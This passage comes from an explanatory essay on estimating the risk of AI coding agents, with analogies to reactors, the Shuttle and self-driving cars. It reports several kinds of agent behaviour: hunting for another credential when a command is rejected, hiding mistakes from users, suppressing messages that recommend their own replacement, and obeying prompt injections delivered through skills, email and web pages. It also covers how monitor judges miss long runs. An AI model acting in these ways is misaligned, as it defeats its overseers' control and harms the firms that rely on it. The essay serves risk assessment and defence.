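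The same method would suit the software company. Suppose six destructive commands get past the permission check in a year and no data is permanently lost. The reviewer approved five by mistake, and each of those had a 2% chance of coinciding with a failed backup. In the sixth case, the agent used the powerful credential, which can also delete the backups, but happened to delete a test database. The analyst thinks it could just as easily have deleted a live one.

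5 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.6 expected losses

The clean record alone is consistent with anything from zero to three losses a year. The precursors give a much more specific figure, most of which comes from one event.

But the result is only as accurate as the model. An analyst who didn't know that the credential could delete the backups would score the sixth event at 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the total would fall to 0.11. Nuclear models have had similar gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that they assume reactor vessels can't fail and plants always follow safety requirements, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. A near miss at least gives the analyst a reason to check what the credential could have reached.

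### The Space Shuttle

As a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. The program ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, Challenger and Columbia. That is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 19.

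| Estimate per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

Failure-path models should not be blamed for the managers' figure, which was wrong by a factor of over a thousand. Feynman described a document in which NASA argued that, because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was necessarily close to 1, an argument based on what NASA wanted.

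A simple count of past failures was much more accurate. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public during launches, had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman used his judgement to adjust this rate, suggesting 1 in 50 for mature rockets and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. The adjusted rate was close to the Shuttle's eventual record, even though the earlier rockets were different and most carried no crew.

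NASA later used a detailed risk model to estimate how dangerous each stage of the program had been. The estimated risk was roughly 1 in 10 for early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. It stayed much the same for the first 25 flights and fell mainly after the two accidents forced engineers to fix the causes, rather than steadily as NASA gained experience. The overall rate of 1 in 68 therefore averages vehicles with very different risks, and may not describe any particular flight well.

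The retrospective model was made with hindsight, and it may have overcorrected and put the risk too high. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before it would have been only about 8%.

Both accidents had precursors. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and pieces of insulating foam had broken off and hit the spacecraft. Each time the Shuttle returned safely, it became easier to regard the damage as acceptable. In precursor analysis, the same flights are evidence of danger, because the analyst estimates how much more damage the vehicle could have survived. An agent that has twice found an unauthorized credential and done nothing harmful with it would be a similar warning for the software company.

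### Self-driving cars

Observed rates have worked best for self-driving cars. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and the self-driving company Waymo (2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million self-driven miles with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas. The human baseline came from about 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
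|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

(The intervals follow from Waymo's counts and treat the human baseline as exact.)

Older cars in the human baseline explain little of the difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% against newer cars with modern safety features. Using insurance claims also avoids a problem with police records, which miss many minor crashes by human drivers. Comparing those records with every scrape a self-driving company reports would make self-driving cars look worse than they are.

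Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used crash reports instead of claims and covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less common than for human drivers on similar roads (interval 39% to 99%), and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common (interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's published record to September 2025 covers 127 million miles and shows 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in these comparisons, but outsiders can check the counts because US companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency.

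Observed incident rates work well for self-driving fleets because a fleet drives millions of fairly similar miles, crashes usually become known immediately, and insurers have long records on human drivers for comparison.

Deaths are still too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers. At the US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles and would have a 20% chance of causing none. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human average. A fleet that did have a death would need more miles. The large reduction in serious injuries is good evidence that deaths will fall too, but indirect, because the crashes that kill people may differ from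 the ones that injure them.

A fleet with a good average safety record can also have a specific fault. In late 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after its cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. These events hardly affected a crash rate measured over more than 100 million miles, and they might not have occurred at all in cities where the cars met few school buses. Similarly, the record of a fleet that has driven mostly in warm cities might not show faults in how its cars handle snow.

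Fault trees for self-driving cars have been less informative about actual crash rates. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, built one with 29 basic events and assigned failure rates to keep the total within a design target of 100 failures per billion hours. The perception system, which interprets the sensor data, accounted for 46% of the total. At 25 miles an hour, the target would mean one collision in 250 million miles, while Waymo's insurance record has a claim about every 2.3 million. Some of those claims would have involved no failure by the car, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large shows that a design target can be a poor forecast. The tree is more useful for deciding how reliable each component should be.

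### What AI agents share with these industries

Agents don't resemble any one of these technologies in every respect.

| | Reactors | Shuttle | Self-driving cars | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | Hundreds of reactor-years before the first major US accident | 135 flights | Over 100 million miles | 120,000 sessions a year at one company |
| Stable design | For decades, with upgrades | Mostly, with redesigns after accidents | Frequent updates, but the same task | New models every few months, often with new tasks |
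| Known failure modes | Many, from physics and engineering | Many, but NASA misjudged some | Crash types known from human drivers | Still being discovered |
| Feedback | Slow for accidents, faster for near misses | After each flight | Usually immediate | Fast for deletions, slow or absent for leaks |
| Outside baseline | Little before the 1970s | Other rockets | Human drivers | Rarely measured |

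For common failures such as destructive commands, the coding agent is most like a self-driving car, so an incident rate is the natural measure. That rate will probably stay useful through small updates. Permanent losses are more like core melts, so the company needs a failure-path model for them. Precursors are the best available check on that model.

A company that deploys a new model, or gives an agent a major new permission, is in a position like NASA's during the early Shuttle flights. The Shuttle's risk fell when engineers removed specific causes of failure, so it would be a mistake to assume that an agent is getting safer merely because it has run longer.

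Agents differ from reactors most in their unfamiliar failure modes. Unlike a pump when a valve closes, an agent may look for a way around an obstacle, such as another credential when somebody rejects its command. In other markets too, Trout finds that insurers have priced recognized risks fairly well and have been badly surprised by others. Cyber insurers' claims came to only 32% of premiums in 2017, despite the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, and they then faced $32.5 billion in insured losses. Data deletion by agents is now a recognized risk, but insurers and modellers have much less basis for pricing a kind of failure that no agent has yet shown.

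Agents also lack the human baseline that makes the car results easy to interpret. Engineers delete production databases too, but few companies record how often this happens per migration. To find out whether its agent is safer than the people it replaced, the software company could assign a random sample of the same migrations to engineers and log their destructive commands in the same way.

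## When an estimate holds for another deployment

A company that is about to deploy an agent has no record of its own, so it has to use estimates from other deployments. Suppose a second firm plans to run the same coding agent for 120,000 sessions a year, and the software company tells it to expect 0.71 permanent data losses a year. That figure could be far too low, far too high or about right by luck, depending on how the two deployments differ.

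### What each estimate assumes

An incident rate from one deployment applies to another without adjustment only if the two have similar tasks, permissions, safeguards, users and attackers. If they differ in a known way, an analyst can sometimes adjust the rate.

A failure-path model can still apply when the deployments differ in more ways. It transfers if the same chains of events lead to the loss in both places and the second firm can measure the steps that differ. If the second firm has a more careful reviewer, it can put its own reviewer's error rate into the company's fault tree and keep the rest. If the second firm's agent also manages the backups, the tree has the wrong structure, and changing its probabilities won't correct that. Karim and colleagues likewise carry over only the form of their equation from one domain to another.

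Software engineers have studied part of this problem since the 1980s. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's *operational profile* as its inputs and how often each one occurs. If testers choose cases at random in these proportions, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in use. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) states that the profile was originally meant to make tests as realistic as possible, so that the reliability figures would be realistic too.

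Musa and Ackerman treat a program's failure rate as constant only if neither the program nor its usage profile changes, as with software built permanently into a computer terminal. A coding agent and its usage profile don't stay the same for long.

Testers can also depart from the profile on purpose. In one project that Musa and Ackerman describe, testers limited repetition to find faults sooner, and they expected the failure rate in real use to be half the rate in testing. Safety benchmarks for agents depart much further from ordinary use, and there is usually no known factor for converting their results to a rate in ordinary use.

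Past logs aren't enough to determine the future profile. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that conversation history alone can't identify the process behind later user inputs, so someone has to justify the link between a benchmark and its intended use. A large sample doesn't replace that justification. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires enough runs, test inputs that represent real use, and evidence that good results extend beyond the tested cases.

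### Reweighting by known differences

If only the mix of sessions differs between two deployments, the analyst can calculate the new rate by *reweighting*:

r* = Σ r(z) × q*(z)

Here r(z) is the incident rate for sessions of type *z* in the first deployment, and q*(z) is the share of sessions of that type in the second. At the software company, the agent issues destructive commands in 0.01% of routine sessions and 0.91% of migrations. At the second firm, 60% of sessions are migrations.

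| | Software company | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 90% | 40% |
| Migrations | 10% | 60% |
| Destructive commands per session | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001 | 0.4 × 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.0091 = 0.0055 |
| Destructive commands a year | 120 | 660 |
| Losses a year, with the shared credential | 0.71 | 3.9 |
| Losses a year, without it | 0.12 | 0.66 |

The last two rows assume that the permission check misses 5% of commands at both firms. The backups then fail in 11.8% of cases if one credential can defeat both safeguards, and in 2% if it can't.

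If the second firm has such a credential, it should expect 3.9 losses a year, 5.5 times the imported figure of 0.71. If it doesn't, it should expect 0.66, which is close to the imported figure only because the firm's riskier work and safer permissions nearly cancel out. A third firm might see this agreement and use 0.71 too. If it had the original company's mix of work and no shared credential, it should expect 0.12 losses a year, about a sixth of the figure it used.

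The second firm can reweight the rate of destructive commands by type of session because the company has counted enough of them. About 109 of the company's 120 destructive commands a year come from migrations, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0075 to 0.011 for the migration rate. Permanent losses are too rare to sort by type of session, so the firm needs the fault tree to estimate what happens after a command.

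Adjusting for several differences at once takes much more data. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated an evaluation that divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. They required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in a group before relying on it. The groups that met this standard contained only 21% of the new agent's runs when the evaluation had 600 labels, and 80% when it had 4,800.

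If the first deployment has no data for some type of session, the analyst can report a range. Suppose 5% of a third firm's sessions involve restoring old archives, which the company's agent has never done, and the other 95% have the company's usual mix. The familiar sessions contribute 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095 commands per session. The new ones could contribute between 0 and 0.05, so the firm could have between 114 and 6,114 sessions with a destructive command a year. This range is too wide for most decisions. If the firm had good reason to think that at most 1 in 50 archive sessions would go wrong, the upper end would fall to 234.

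### Checking the cause of a difference

Reweighting assumes that a session of a given type is equally risky in both deployments. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) use a hypothetical medical trial to show when such an assumption is reasonable. Researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the effects measured in each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

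Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skills don't influence the response to the treatment, but they vary with age. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier but the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to adjust the result. They can't tell from the skills data which case they are in.

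The second firm could make the same mistake in counting 60% of its sessions as migrations. Suppose its ticketing system labels any session that touches a database file as a migration, but only 10% of its sessions do what the software company would call a migration. The other sessions with that label are routine edits. The firm's true command rate is 0.001, the same as the company's, and reweighting by the label gives 5.5 times the true rate. Reading a few dozen tickets would reveal the problem.

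Pearl and Bareinboim use the term *transportability* for whether a result from one population can be carried over to another, and they conclude that this is a causal question that statistics alone can't answer. The analyst represents the assumptions in a *selection diagram*, which shows the causes that operate in both populations and marks every variable whose causes may work differently in the second. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that nothing relevant to it has changed. If the analyst has to mark every variable, nothing transfers. Given this diagram, the procedure in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) determines whether the populations have enough in common for the result to transfer, but the analyst still has to justify the diagram's assumptions.

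The calculation above marks the mix of sessions and the powers of the credential as different at the second firm, but treats the reviewer as the same. That may be wrong, because a reviewer who has to check 660 destructive commands a year instead of 120 might become careless. If the reviewer's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, the expected losses without the shared credential would double to 1.3 a year. The firm can avoid this assumption by measuring its own reviewer's error rate.

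Simple reweighting is unsuitable for some variables because the agent itself affects them. Suppose long sessions are riskier, and a new agent tends to work longer than the old one. Reweighting with the old agent's session lengths would give a rate that is too low. The firm needs the new agent's session lengths, which it can get only by running that agent.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Many reports on agent safety include a warning that results may not generalize. A firm that wants to apply a result to its own deployment would get more help from a list of the conditions that must stay the same for the result to hold.

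### The same model in different settings

Several benchmarks have tested different combinations of a model and a *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses, and attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of cases, depending on the combination. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) ran all 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses on the same 328 cases. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. The agent also finished its task in nearly all of the unsafe runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would have missed the problem.

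Every case in *AgentS4D* contains a planted risk, so 68.0% isn't a rate for ordinary sessions. It is also an average across 20 systems, while a firm will deploy only one.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) give a clearer comparison of harnesses in *ClawsBench*. They built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and ran 7,224 trials with six models and four harnesses. With instructions for using the services but no additional safety rules, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 18% of safety trials on a harness called OpenClaw and in 48% on Google's Gemini CLI. With safety rules and other general guidance added, the rates were 23% and 33%. A firm that switched between these harnesses without updating its estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

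Harnesses don't always matter this much. With all the instructions in place, Claude Code and Codex had unsafe rates within three percentage points of OpenClaw's for the same models. Li, Choe and colleagues read the source code of OpenClaw and Gemini CLI and traced the difference for Flash-Lite to how the harnesses handle safety. OpenClaw refuses most system commands unless they are on an approved list, while Gemini CLI has a "fail-open" design, which lets actions through by default. This explanation is more useful to another firm than the two percentages, because the firm can check which design its harness uses.

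*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the same scaffold can improve one model's safety score and worsen another's. The study used 60,112 evaluations to compare six models answering directly with the same models in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

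Part of the average fall came from the test itself, because splitting up the questions often removed the multiple-choice options before the copies of the model saw them. Changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can alter scores by 5 to 20 points on its own. The tests also measured qualities such as bias and truthfulness rather than destructive actions. Even so, Opus and Llama had opposite results, so a firm shouldn't apply an average correction for a scaffold to its own model.

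Relative effects may transfer better than absolute rates. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could, for example, suppress a message recommending its own replacement. They varied 12 features of each situation independently and measured how each one changed the odds of misconduct. The odds are p / (1 − p), and

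new odds = old odds × odds ratio

Suppose an instruction to act independently doubles the odds of a destructive command. In a staged test, the rate of destructive commands rises from 30% to 46%. In the company's migrations, it rises from 0.91% to 1.8%. The company can reuse the odds ratio, but adding the test's 16 percentage points to its own rate would give about 17% instead of 1.8%.

Järviniemi and colleagues found some fairly consistent effects. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Other effects depended on the developer. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's. The researchers had adjusted the situations until models misbehaved often enough to study, and they warn that the results may not transfer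 to ordinary use.

### When the judge doesn't transfer

A borrowed correction for measurement errors can fail as well. Evaluators who use a language model as a judge often measure its errors on one set of runs and correct later results with

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

An estimate that relies on a judge holds for a new agent only if the judge makes the same errors on that agent's runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges recognized 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18–48% among the longest third.

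Suppose a judge catches 90% of the short sessions in which an agent hides a mistake from its user and 40% of the long ones, with no false alarms. At the software company, 80% of these sessions are short, so the judge catches 80% overall. At the second firm, only 20% are short, so it catches 50%. If the second firm has 600 such sessions, the judge flags 300. Dividing 300 by the software company's 80% catch rate gives an estimate of 375 sessions, well below the actual 600.

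In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this kind of correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points. It never put the four agents in the right order in 250 attempts, although the simulation gave it the judge's exact average error rates. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs reduced the largest average error to less than 0.3 points. The estimate is the average over all runs of

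prediction + (checked / probability of checking) × (correct label − prediction)

where "checked" is 1 if a person checked the run and 0 otherwise. If people check one run in ten, each error they find counts ten times, to stand for the errors in runs they didn't check. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

The method is less precise for rare behavior. If the second firm checked all the flagged sessions and 1 in 100 of the others, it would expect to find only three of the 300 cases that the judge missed.

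### A new model or new tools

When the supplier replaces the model, the old command rate may be too high or too low. The estimates for later steps of the fault tree are more reliable, because a new model doesn't change what a credential can delete or whether a backup restores. The reviewer's error rate is an exception. A model that explains its commands more persuasively, or tries again after a rejection, will get more of them approved, so a tree that still uses the old 5% error rate will underestimate the losses.

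Replaying old sessions with the new model can reveal a change in the command rate before release, though deployment simulation has misestimated the rate of one behavior by a factor of 21. The firm should also show its reviewer some of the new model's commands, mixed with ordinary ones, and count the mistaken approvals.

When an agent gets new tools, both estimates are usually too low. The observed incident rate comes from sessions in which the agent couldn't take the new actions, and the failure-path model has no branch for them. In *ClawsBench*, agents on OpenClaw that had no instructions for the office services took unsafe actions in at most 4% of safety trials, but they also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. They were safe mainly because they could do little. With instructions and safety rules, they completed 39–63% of the tasks and acted unsafely in 7–23% of safety trials.

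Combining tools may add to the danger. Tasks that involved several services had an unsafe rate 10.4 points higher than tasks with one, although Li, Choe and colleagues note that their multi-service tasks may have been more complex. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts from old conversations aren't evidence that such forecasts would hold up if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Before adding a tool, a firm should list what the agent could reach with it, add the missing branches to the tree and try the tool on a disposable copy of its system.

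### Attackers who adapt

An average success rate across attack methods underestimates how often attacks will succeed when the attacker can choose the method. *ClawSafety* (2026) measured how often models on OpenClaw obeyed hostile instructions that arrived in different ways. A *skill* here is an add-on file of instructions that the harness treats as trusted.

| Source of the hostile instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
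|---|---|---|
| Skill | 55% | 90% |
| Email | 45% | 75% |
| Web page | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 75% |

A firm whose agent reads web pages but no email or outside skills could reasonably start from the figure for web pages. If the agent accepts all three, an attacker who knows these results will use a skill, so the firm should plan for 55% with Sonnet instead of the average of 40%. Reweighting the average doesn't work here because the attacker chooses where to attack after seeing which attack works best.

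Even the highest figure in such a table may be too low, since real attackers can revise a failed attempt. In *AgentS4D*, the attacker knows the task but must write the hostile text in advance and can't change it while the agent is working. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule so that every system would face the same attacks, which makes comparisons fairer but leaves out attackers who learn from their failures.

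A fault tree can keep its structure in this case, but the probability for the attacked step has to be the chance that an attacker succeeds over a whole campaign rather than in one attempt. To estimate it, the firm can hire red-teamers, give them the time and information a real attacker would have, and record whether they eventually succeed.

### Several agents at once

Tests of single agents can badly underestimate the risk from a team, as Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating showed. Gringras's results suggest that such tests can occasionally overestimate it, since Llama 4 became less sycophantic when several copies shared the work. To estimate a team's risk reliably, evaluators need to test the whole team and count failures per completed job, because a rate per agent isn't comparable when one job involves ten agents.

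A failure-path model can underestimate losses when one agent checks another. Suppose the second firm has no shared credential and replaces its human reviewer with a copy of the coding agent's model. In a test, the copy wrongly approves 5% of commands written by engineers, so the firm keeps its estimate of 0.66 losses a year. But the copy may misread a database in the same way as the agent that wrote the command. If it wrongly approves 40% of the agent's own destructive commands, the firm should expect 5.3 losses a year. Testing the copy on the agent's real mistakes would reveal the difference.

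### Failures shared by all customers

One customer's fault tree may be accurate for that customer but useless for estimating the worst year across all customers, because it leaves out shocks that hit many customers at once, which Xu and colleagues analyzed for insurers.

Pooled records make estimates of failures from faulty updates look more certain than they are. The upper limit of 0.05 losses per million sessions, based on 60 million sessions without a loss at 500 firms, holds only if sessions are independent. The chance that an update is faulty should be estimated from the number of updates. If the developer released three that year and none was faulty, the 95% upper limit for that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The millions of sessions hardly change this limit.

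The developer can reduce the danger by giving each update to a small share of customers first and watching for similar failures at several of them. Insurers can look for the same pattern in their claims if they record which model version each customer was using.

### Testing a borrowed estimate

The second firm can find out in about six days of work whether to use the company's rate of destructive commands. In its first 2,000 sessions, it should expect two such commands at the company's rate and 11 at the reweighted rate. If it sees 11, it can safely reject the company's rate, which would produce 11 or more by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such trials.

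The firm should decide the length of the trial in advance. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every session and stops when the result looks decisive, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated this kind of monitoring over 3,000 runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

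A six-day trial gives almost no direct evidence about permanent losses, but in the same week the firm can list what each credential can delete, test its reviewer and try to restore its backups. From the results, it could tell whether to expect closer to 3.9 losses a year or 0.66.

The best evidence depends on the decision the firm has to make.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What has to hold |
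|---|---|---|
| How often will a frequent, small loss happen? | An incident rate from the firm's own logs, or another firm's rate after reweighting | The model is the same, and each type of session is equally risky in both places |
| Which safeguard should the firm improve? | A failure-path model with measured failure rates, after STPA or a security review has looked for missing paths | The ranking stays the same when the inputs change by a plausible amount |
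| What will happen in a new deployment? | A borrowed failure-path model with the changed steps measured again, followed by a short trial | The same causes lead to the loss, and somebody has checked why the deployments differ |
| How likely is a rare catastrophe? | A failure-path model and near misses for a rough range, with a clean record as an upper limit | The model includes shared causes, and the firm can act on a range that may span a factor of ten or more |
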